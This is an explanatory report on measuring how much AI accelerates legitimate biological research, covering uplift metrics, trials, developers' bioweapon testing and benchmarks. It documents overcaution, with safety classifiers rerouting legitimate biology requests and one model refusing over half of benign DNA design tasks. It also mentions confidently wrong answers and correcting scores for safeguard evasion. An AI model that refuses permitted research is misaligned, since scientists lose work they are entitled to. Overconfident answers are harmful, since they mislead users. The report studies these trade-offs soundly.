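# Measuring how much AI speeds up legitimate biological research

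## What research output is and what it means for AI to raise it

Biological research is the study of living things, from single molecules to whole populations, and much of medicine and farming depends on it. Since about 2023, many biologists have used general-purpose AI systems, mainly large language models. These programs learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise papers, write code and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build them test closely whether someone could use them to cause biological harm, but know far less about how much they raise the output of ordinary biologists.

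Measuring AI's effect on research output is hard partly because "output" can mean several things, and AI can raise one without raising the others. For example, a scientist who reads papers twice as fast does not necessarily discover more.

### The nine steps of a project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divided biomedical research into nine tasks. Suppose a laboratory suspects that a certain protein helps to cause scarring in the liver. Its project would go roughly like this:

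1. Reading: the scientists work through what others have published on the protein and on scarring.
2. Hypothesis: they propose that blocking the protein slows the scarring.
3. Experiment design: they choose the cells, the number of samples and the comparison.
4. Approvals: an ethics committee reviews the plan, and the laboratory obtains its permits.
5. Experiment (physical): they grow the cells, treat them and photograph them under a microscope.
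6. Data analysis: they turn the images into numbers and test for a difference.
7. Interpretation: they decide what the difference means, and whether something duller could explain it.
8. Writing: they draft the paper.
9. Publication: a journal sends the draft to other scientists for criticism (peer review), and the authors revise it.

Only the experiment is done in a wet lab, where people or robots handle cells, chemicals and other material. The other eight steps happen at desks and in committees, and some projects run entirely in silico, meaning on a computer. The steps don't always happen in order. A reviewer may ask for another experiment, or an odd result may lead researchers to reconsider the hypothesis.

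Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior researchers about projects they had led from conception to publication in leading journals. The projects took 72 months on average, of which about 52 were spent on non-physical steps. Much of that time is spent waiting, which limits how much a language model can save, even though it can help directly with the work in these steps. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days, and one study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. Software that cut those six hours to one would barely shorten the 17 weeks.

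Biology or a fixed procedure sets some of the delays in the physical step, and faster thinking or handling does not shorten them. For example, finding out what a treatment does after three months takes three months. Such delays are called non-compressible time.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they would have achieved with only their other tools (the counterfactual). In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise define human uplift studies as measuring how much access to a model changes people's performance relative to a counterfactual. They call the name a misnomer because people in some of these studies did no better with AI, or did worse.

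Write *Y*₁ for the outcome with AI and *Y*₀ for the outcome without it. There are two ways to express uplift:

- as a ratio, *Y*₁ ÷ *Y*₀
- as a difference, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had a language model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The uplift was 3 as a ratio (60% ÷ 20%), or 40 percentage points as a difference.

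Ten people are too few to show whether the model helped. If it made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put three or more of them in the AI group about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues report no statistically significant effect and call the notion of uplift itself "not well defined".

Reporting uplift as a ratio can give a very different impression from reporting it as a difference. A rise in success from 1% to 3% is a threefold uplift, but only two more people in a hundred succeed. Working out how much extra research gets done requires either the difference or both the ratio and the starting rate. Time savings are usually reported as an acceleration factor, the old time divided by the new, so 2x means the work takes half as long.

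The harder problem is choosing *Y*₀. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies and heard that some control groups had basic internet search, while others had specialist software or human experts to consult. A biologist who loses access to one AI model today still has search engines, statistics packages, colleagues and, quite possibly, another company's model. The uplift from a new model may therefore be large compared with no AI but small compared with last year's version. Both figures can be correct, but readers can't interpret either without knowing the comparison.

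### Task time, project duration, throughput and value

People often use "productivity" for four different quantities. Time per task is how long one step takes, such as analysing a set of images. Project duration is the time from a project's start to its end. Throughput is the amount of research of a given quality that a person, laboratory or field completes per unit of time. Value is what the findings are worth to other scientists or to patients.

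Suppose a laboratory has one microscope, which can run for 40 hours a week and is fully booked. Each experiment needs 20 hours of imaging, so the microscope can serve two experiments a week. One analyst, who also works 40 hours a week, spends 16 hours analyzing the images from each experiment. After the laboratory adopts an AI system, analysis takes 8 hours per experiment, including verification time, which is the time the analyst spends checking the system's output.

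| | Before | With AI | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis per experiment | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2x |
| Imaging plus analysis, per experiment | 36 hours | 28 hours | about 1.3x |
| Experiments completed per week | 2 | 2 | none |

The analyst has gained 16 hours a week and each result arrives a day sooner, but the laboratory completes the same number of experiments as before. AI did not speed up the microscope, which is the bottleneck, the step that limits the rate of the whole process.

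If analysis had been the bottleneck, the same tool would have raised throughput. Suppose each experiment had needed 32 hours of analysis. The analyst could then have finished 1.25 experiments a week, and the microscope would have stood partly idle. Halving the analysis time would have raised throughput to 2 experiments a week, a gain of 1.6x, before the microscope became the limit. Doubling the speed of one task can therefore leave throughput unchanged, double it, or do anything in between, depending on whether that task is the bottleneck and how much spare capacity the other steps have.

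It can even make projects take longer. Suppose the analyst uses the free hours to design a third experiment every week. The microscope can still handle only two, so the queue grows by one a week. After ten weeks, throughput is unchanged, but ten experiments are waiting and a new one must wait five weeks for its turn.

Laboratories seem to face something like this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's own staff, reports that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. The staff expect the shortage to worsen as AI makes hypotheses easier to produce. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI also helps mostly with desk work. In *Science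 at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

Throughput can also rise even when no single task gets faster. An automated chemistry system described by Hebenstreit and colleagues handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times the manual rate of one experiment per half day. If it ran full batches around the clock, each batch took about four and a half hours, close to the time a chemist needs for one experiment, so nearly all of the gain came from running experiments in parallel and without breaks.

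Value is the quantity people care about most and the hardest of the four to measure, partly because people change what they do once a tool speeds up part of their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing changes to a program. Each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a program change. The engineer keeps the same split of hours and now produces four documents and eight changes a day, instead of four of each.

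The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which is an uplift of 33% (8 ÷ 6 = 1.33). The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours, which is an uplift of 50% (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5). The gain in value lies between these figures, because the extra changes are worth something but were not worth making when they took longer. If value is the square root of documents times changes, one formula an economist might choose, it rises by 41%. If AI speeds up changes fivefold, the uplift is 67% measured by the old day's work, 124% by value and 200% by the new day's work. METR notes that this ordering assumes people know how much AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, which they may not.

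People's estimates of their own gains show a similar pattern. In a survey of 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of the work. For example, if a biologist makes forty charts in an afternoon with AI but would once have made only the five she needed, the hours saved on the other thirty-five count toward speed but add little value.

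The value of research output can also rise while throughput stays the same. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested five existing drugs as treatments for liver scarring, two that he chose and three that the company's Co-Scientist system proposed. Two of the system's candidates worked in liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This is weak evidence, because only five drugs were tested and the company is reporting on its own system. Still, better choices of what to test would make each hour on a fully booked microscope more valuable, and that gain would not show up in measurements of task time.

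### The ladder of measures

Researchers can judge whether AI helps biology by measuring benchmark scores, task time, completed experiments, papers, products or human welfare. Each successive measure is closer to what matters, but AI's contribution to it is harder to determine.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring key. The results are easy to attribute to the model because it does all the work. But benchmarks usually don't involve a biologist, and Paskov and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly. Researchers can include people by timing them on a task with and without AI, which still isolates AI's effect fairly well. The success of a completed experiment is harder to attribute to AI, because it also depends on the equipment, the supplies and the skill of whoever did it.

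Papers also depend on the work of co-authors, reviewers and editors, and they appear late. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite delays of 91 to 639 days between submission and publication, during which several generations of AI models can be released. The number of papers is also an uncertain measure of output, because if AI makes writing easier, researchers can spread the same findings over more papers.

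The counterfactual is harder to estimate for products. One company reported going from discovery to a candidate drug for lung scarring in 18 months, compared with the usual five or six years at least. That is a speedup of more than 3x, but the comparison is with other teams' projects on other targets. Nobody knows how long the same team would have needed without AI. The effect on welfare, meaning longer and healthier lives, is even harder to estimate because it also depends on clinical trials, regulators, manufacturers, doctors and prices.

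An increase at one stage of research need not lead to an increase at the next. In Anthropic's study *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 randomly chosen social scientists got access to Claude Code, a program that writes and runs computer code on its own. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. Six months may have been too short, or a later step may have held up the extra projects. Biologists often have to do lab work, such as growing cells, that most social scientists don't, so it would be surprising if they turned extra projects into papers more easily.

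### Randomised trials and observational studies

Anthropic's study was a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI system. With enough people, the two groups will on average be alike in skill, ambition, funding and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Researchers then compare the groups on an endpoint, an outcome they chose in advance. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, they can attribute it to the AI.

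In an observational study, people choose whether to use the tool, and researchers compare those who did with those who did not. This costs less than a randomized experiment and can cover millions of people, but the people who choose AI may have been more productive all along. Anthropic's data contain both kinds of comparison. Social scientists who had already adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who had not, while access assigned at random led to no additional papers. Much of the adopters' lead most likely came from differences that existed before they adopted AI, though they had also had longer to learn the tools.

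Trials also have weaknesses, and AI makes several of them worse. Participants know whether they have the tool, so their expectations can bias the results. A company may update the model during the trial. Control groups also use AI they get elsewhere. In Anthropic's trial, 42% of the scientists with free access used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. The trial therefore compared somewhat more AI use with somewhat less, so the difference between the groups would reflect only a small part of any effect of using AI at all.

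It may soon be hard to find anyone willing to be in a control group. METR (2026) began a new trial with software developers in August 2025 and found that a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so the trial would understate the speedup. When a trial is impractical, researchers can look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some groups but not others. They can then compare how each group's output changed, a method known as difference-in-differences.

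## Why AI developers test for harmful biological skills first

Before releasing a new model, some AI companies run uplift studies and other tests in biology. Nearly all of these tests concern weapons, and companies use the results in deciding which biological questions the model will answer for the public. Most of the reasons for testing for harm first are sound, though several do less to explain why so few tests of benefits have followed.

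### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company would then apply. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

A model crosses the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and to use it. A model crosses the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the rare specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and weapons that would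 do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It puts the number of such specialists at perhaps hundreds.

Both thresholds define danger as uplift, so both need a counterfactual. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If each model raised a team's chances by 20% over the model before it, no single release would look alarming, but after five releases the chances would be about 2.5 times as high. Studies of ordinary biologists have no agreed baseline date, which is one reason their results are hard to combine.

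Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic applies classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and intervene when the subject is dangerous. It exempts some trusted users, rewards outsiders who find ways around the protections, and guards the model against theft. At the higher threshold, equally strong protections cover more kinds of requests. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on release.

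Anthropic has applied the wider restrictions even when it wasn't sure that a model had reached the higher threshold. In June 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model fell short of that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it released Mythos 5.1 with a *System Card* (2026), the account of testing that accompanies a release. It again placed the model below the higher threshold but applied the wider restrictions. The public gets the same model under the name Fable, with those restrictions switched on.

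Other developers use similar language. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. They also object that companies carry out such promises with different tasks, scoring rules and reports, so nobody can compare the results.

### How the tests work

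Benchmarks are the cheapest tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked at eight developers and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the hardest benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

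In longer automated tasks, a model works alone with software for hours. Anthropic used one such task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model received measurements of an unnamed property for a set of RNA sequences, and had to predict the property for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field, who had two to three hours each. Mythos 5.1's average result over eight attempts beat at least three-quarters of them on both prediction and design.

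In red teaming, experts try to get the model's help with a harmful plan and then rate what they received. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0. The scores are rough because there were few raters and they disagreed widely. They are also guesses about uplift, because each expert had to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

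An uplift trial replaces that guess with a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three groups: people with ordinary tools, the AI system on its own, and people working with the system. If *H*, *A* and *HA* are the performance of these groups, harmful uplift is the usual ratio, *U* = *HA* ÷ *H*. A second ratio, *S* = *HA* ÷ max(*H*, *A*), compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone. If people score 20 points, the system 50 and the combination 60, then *U* is 3 but *S* is only 1.2, because most of the gain would come from people passing on the model's own work.

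The uplift ratio suits novices much better than trained people. If a novice could never have done the task alone, *H* is zero and any success with AI makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. A working scientist who already succeeds 80% of the time can reach a ratio of at most 1.25, even if AI cuts the work from a month to a week. Ho and Berg noticed a similar ceiling in a 2025 trial, in which Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times an internet-only score of 25%. That threshold works out to 125%, which nobody could have reached if the highest possible score was 100%. Measuring ordinary research therefore requires outcomes such as time, quality or the number of finished experiments, in addition to rerunning the weapons trials with better-qualified participants.

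### The reasons for putting harm first

Missing a danger can do far more harm than missing a benefit. A company that underestimates how much its model helps biologists can correct the estimate later. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that evaluators should concentrate on pandemic-scale harm. They wanted the tests done before release, because there may be little chance to stop such harm once it has begun.

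Behavioural scientists usually try hardest to avoid false alarms. For harmful uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues would rather accept false alarms than miss a real effect, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety.

This is the best of the reasons, and it is enough to justify testing for harm first, but developers still need to ask about benefits. Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluators to identify the most worrying abilities partly so that safety measures would not hinder useful research.

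Rules also define thresholds by harm. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, had a category of "dual-use" models. The term refers to things with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the definition that Pannu and colleagues quote from the order covers only performance at tasks that pose serious risks. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Because the frameworks came before these laws, the laws can explain why companies still test for harm but not why they started.

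Anthropic's own policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy requires evidence about dangerous abilities, an account of the safeguards and, in some cases, outside review. For benefits it requires only an explanation, which a company can write without knowing how much research its models have added. The February 2026 report spent about four pages on the benefits of Anthropic "operating as a frontier AI company", under headings on beneficial uses of AI, safer industry practices and informing the world.

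Developers also have little time between model releases to run long studies. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If it had started a six-month trial like its study of social scientists at the first launch, the trial would still have been running at the third. Even safety tests have run late. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026).

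Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, then running a new trial only when the prediction passes a set limit. Researchers could do the same for legitimate work, but they would first need enough trials with working scientists to fit the regression. Measuring benefits doesn't have to meet a release deadline, because the company can do it after release, when real laboratories are using the model.

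A fourth reason is that narrow tasks are easy to grade, though this explains why the tests are narrow better than it explains why they focus on harm. Dyno's RNA task has a clear score. So does a second Dyno task, in which a model predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Gene therapists use such shells to carry DNA into cells. Anthropic treats both tasks as early indicators of dangerous design skills, but they would be just as easy to grade if a company used them to measure useful skills.

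Tests that are easy to grade also have limits. Anthropic plans to drop one automated test of DNA design because the scoring can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Anthropic now relies on human testers for the higher threshold, as MCNAIR pointed out in an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision. Paying experts to spend days with a model removes most of the cost advantage of testing for harm.

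Companies may also assume that sales will reflect the benefits, since a model that biologists keep paying for presumably helps them. But sales are weak evidence about research output, because a biologist may pay for help with emails and editing, and much of the value of a discovery goes to patients and other scientists who never paid for the model. Sales are least informative where safeguards are strictest, because biologists cannot show demand for a use that the company blocks.

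### Doubts about the harm tests themselves

Despite years of attention, there is still no firm measure of harm. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests of 2025 gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Models had reached the top of most public benchmarks, but nobody knew how those scores translated to laboratory work. Companies described many of their other tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the tests measured. Few tests covered the physical obstacles that sceptics stress, such as the need for hands-on skill and access to equipment.

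Ho and Berg still thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments may create a false sense of security if they lean too heavily on the need for hands-on knowledge.

Both criticisms are arguments for better harm tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues want harmful uplift to become a core measure of AI safety. They argue that research on how people work with AI has the opposite imbalance, with years spent on useful tasks, such as writing and medical decisions, while malicious ones were neglected. The two imbalances can coexist because academic researchers have measured benefits in offices and clinics, while AI companies have measured dangers in biology. Both groups have neglected the benefits in biology.

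There are good reasons to test for harm and benefit in separate trials. Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that findings from harmless tasks carry over to malicious ones. Evaluators of harm want to know the most that a determined attacker could achieve, whereas evaluators of benefit usually want the average gain across typical users. A malicious user may also have to hide what they are doing. For the same reasons, a company cannot conclude that its model is of little use to biologists just because it has shown that the model is of little use to attackers.

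### What the safety tests reveal about ordinary research

The Mythos 5.1 tests included one exercise with a beneficial goal. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the general teams' plans, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model.

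Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. It compared specialists with AI to generalists with AI, and its only evidence about work without AI is what participants believed. The teams produced a plan, which covers the hypothesis and experiment design but not the growing, waiting and measuring that would follow. The result suggests that AI can narrow the gap between a specialist and a competent generalist, though five teams are too few to show by how much. A narrower gap would matter to any laboratory that cannot afford to hire a specialist.

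Anthropic published the boldest figure when it launched Mythos 5, reporting that its protein-design experts had accelerated "aspects of the drug design process" by around ten times. It also reported that the model, working without human help, had produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. The company did not explain how it timed the work or what baseline it used. Even if the tenfold figure is right, it describes only one part of a project. If that part took a tenth of the total time, making it ten times faster would shorten the project by 9%.

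Anthropic measures research acceleration much more seriously in its own field, AI research. One threshold in its policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input may not double the progress. For Mythos 5.1, it reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The company can observe its own staff every day and compare new results with a long record of model performance, but it has no such access or record for the world's biology laboratories. One reason it gives for focusing on AI research is that other fields are harder to assess.

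It is also unclear who gains most. Some evidence suggests that trained users do. In the Mythos 5.1 red teaming, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. Scientists on Anthropic's staff found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. Pannu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, though not by a statistically significant margin. The crop exercise suggests the opposite, since the people with less relevant training nearly caught up. A company cannot determine from these results, or from tests with novices, how much a working scientist gains.

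Even someone interested only in safety has a reason to measure how much AI speeds up ordinary research. Anthropic concedes that its automated tests may miss the risk from "improvements in general capabilities that make biological research more productive". If AI speeds up biology in general, it changes what everyone can do, including people with bad intentions and people who develop vaccines. A company that does not measure this effect judges risk without some of the relevant information.

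### The cost of blocked requests

Safeguards hinder legitimate biologists and can affect a wide range of their requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's own tests.

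That figure is weak evidence about research, because most of the improvement concerned everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models, in which Fable keeps strong biology safeguards and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

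The usual error rate also leaves out much of the help that legitimate researchers lose. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier stops a request outside the range it is meant to cover. That range includes dual-use research, so when a vaccine scientist asks a legitimate question about a virus and gets the weaker model, the classifier has worked as intended and no error is counted. At launch, the company also reported that its safeguards of all kinds affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all users, including programmers and lawyers. The share was presumably far higher for molecular biologists.

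Some of this caution is justified because useful and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier cannot determine a scientist's intent from a request about the venom alone.

Whether a block is worthwhile depends on both sides of a simple inequality:

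*q* × *D* > *N* × *v*

Here *q* is the amount by which the block lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *D* is the damage it would do, *N* is the number of biologists affected and *v* is the value of the research each of them loses in a year. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the block affects 100,000 biologists. If each loses research worth $1,000 a year, the block breaks even by preventing one catastrophe every 100,000 years, but at $20,000 each it must prevent one every 5,000 years.

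Safety testing gives a company a rough idea of *q* but almost none of *v*. Not knowing *v* well may not matter for requests close to weapons work, where the danger is high and few legitimate scientists need an answer, but it matters a great deal for common research methods with a remote chance of misuse. For those, the decision can depend on whether the lost research is worth $1,000 or $20,000.

The value lost also depends on what the biologist uses instead. By the August update, rerouted requests went to Claude Opus 5, which scored 55% on the virology test, compared with 58% for Mythos 5.1. For skills like those, rerouting does little to hinder a biologist or protect the public. When the stronger model is much better, rerouting gives more protection but also loses more research. Companies have begun to measure the gap between the two models for people who might do harm, and making the same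 comparison with working biologists would measure *v*.

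## Benchmarks and laboratory demonstrations

AI companies publish evidence that their models can do useful biology, some from benchmarks and some from demonstrations in which a model works on a real laboratory or data task. The results are strong and have improved quickly. However, few of these studies measure uplift, because few include people who do the same work without AI.

### Writing biology questions that have a right answer

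Competent biologists can analyse the same data differently and reach different conclusions, which makes it hard to write an answer key. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that helps some patients more than others. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that seemed to predict who would respond. A year later another group found no such effect in people with pre-diabetes, and a later analysis of five pooled patient groups found a real but smaller effect. A benchmark that used the first paper's conclusion as its answer would have marked some careful work wrong.

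BioMysteryBench instead uses questions whose answers were established separately. Specialists took real datasets, removed identifying labels and wrote 99 questions about what the labels had recorded. In one question, a laboratory has switched off a gene in some cells, and the model must identify the gene from the activity of all the others. In another, the model must name the virus that infected a patient, which a separate laboratory test has confirmed. Each question writer also submitted an analysis showing that the data contained evidence for the answer. Showing this is much easier than solving the question, because the writer knows what to look for.

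The model gets standard software and access to public databases, and can use any method, because only the final answer is graded. The answers don't depend on anyone's analysis, so the questions can be too hard for people to solve. To find out which questions people could solve, Anthropic gave each one to up to five experts. It calls the 76 questions that at least one expert solved "human-solvable" and the 23 that none solved "human-difficult".

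### What the scores mean

When the benchmark launched in April 2026, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the human-difficult questions. It scored 83% on the human-solvable ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 49% on the human-difficult questions and 90% on the human-solvable ones.

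Part of that improvement may come from changes to the test. After outside feedback, Anthropic removed three human-solvable questions and six of the 23 human-difficult ones. If Mythos Preview had failed all six, removing them would have raised its score on the hard set from 30% to 40%. A safer comparison is between Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which scored 42% on the revised hard set.

The newest results come from Vals AI, a testing company that ran the revised benchmark three times on each model. On 5 November, its *BioMysteryBench* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 81.1% across all questions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol second, with 79.6%, a gap of four answers out of 270. Sonnet took about 18 minutes and cost $2.95 per question, while GPT-6.1 Sol took nine minutes and cost $0.37.

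The benchmark supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's conclusion that current models perform on par with human experts. A question counts as human-solvable if at least one of five experts solved it, so the typical expert might have solved most of the 76 human-solvable questions or only a minority. The 23 questions in the hard set are those that all five experts failed, but another five experts might well solve some of them. If each expert had a 20% chance of solving a question, all five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The post also doesn't report how long the experts took, so it can't be used to calculate an acceleration factor.

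Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is. Anthropic ran each model five times on every question at launch. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times out of five. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved only 44% that reliably and another 44% just once or twice. A benchmark can give partial credit for one success in five, but a scientist without an answer key has to work out which of several conflicting answers to trust. Vals AI found that when models were wrong, they overwhelmingly gave a confident answer instead of expressing doubt.

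Laura Luebbert, who builds software for tracking viral outbreaks, measured a similar problem in a routine task. Her team asked AI agents to collect genetic sequences from a public virus database, and average accuracy ranged from 17% to 91% across systems. In repeated attempts at one request with 266 correct records, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, returned 106, then 15, then 5. An analysis based on one of its incomplete sets dated the origin of the 2014 Ebola outbreak to 1922. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90% once the team gave it a fixed program for retrieving the records. A laboratory can therefore get reliable results, but someone has to build the program or check the output, and that time must be subtracted from any time the agent saves.

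OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that benchmarks built from figures chosen for papers can miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that biologists deal with every day. In November 2026, OpenAI released a set of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data.

### Preparing an experiment for a robot

Some benchmarks test the steps just before a physical experiment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes two benign tasks of this kind alongside one about misuse. In the first benign task, a model designs short pieces of DNA that a scientist could order from a supplier and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program for joining the pieces with a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small measured volumes between containers.

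Liu and colleagues scored each expert individually, which makes their human baseline more informative than BioMysteryBench's. The experts had a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in the area and at least two years of programming. Working without AI, twelve experts averaged 33% on the DNA design task, and nine averaged 20% on the robot task. The best models scored 100% on each task across ten runs.

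The gap probably overstates how much better the models would be in a laboratory. Each expert had at most five hours per task, for a flat fee of $200. They spent 175 hours on the three tasks, about five hours per attempt, so some would probably have done better with more time. A biologist writing such a program at work could also run it on the robot, see what went wrong and fix it.

How a benchmark counts refusals also affects its results. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the DNA design requests, and got its perfect score only after Liu and colleagues corrected for refusals. This correction makes sense for estimating what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, but a legitimate biologist would have got a usable design less than half the time. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which is better for measuring benefits.

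Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task on a real robot, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were and ran its programs. When a program would not start, the assistant sent back the error message and the model corrected the program. All three experiments produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation, possibly because the model had not always checked its work in simulation. Three successes are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty, since a system that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The test had no human comparison, so it shows that the programs worked but not how much time they saved.

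### Three demonstrations

In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5 suggested changes to improve molecular cloning, a standard method of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. Scientists carried out the changes, and the model used the results to suggest more. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. This is a gain in yield, not speed. It matters to a laboratory building a collection of thousands of DNA variants, but makes little difference to a biologist who needs one correct clone and already gets several.

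In Anthropic's demonstration, two Claude models designed protein binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave the models a long set of instructions, open-source design software and 24 to 48 hours. The models chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran the software and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, with no human input into the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Of the designs they ranked first, 49% bound.

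The boldest claim about speed concerns Biomni, a Claude-powered system from Stanford University that connects hundreds of biological databases and programs. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports that a genome-wide association study "can take months" but took Biomni 20 minutes in an early trial. Such a study searches many people's DNA for variants that are more common in those with a certain trait.

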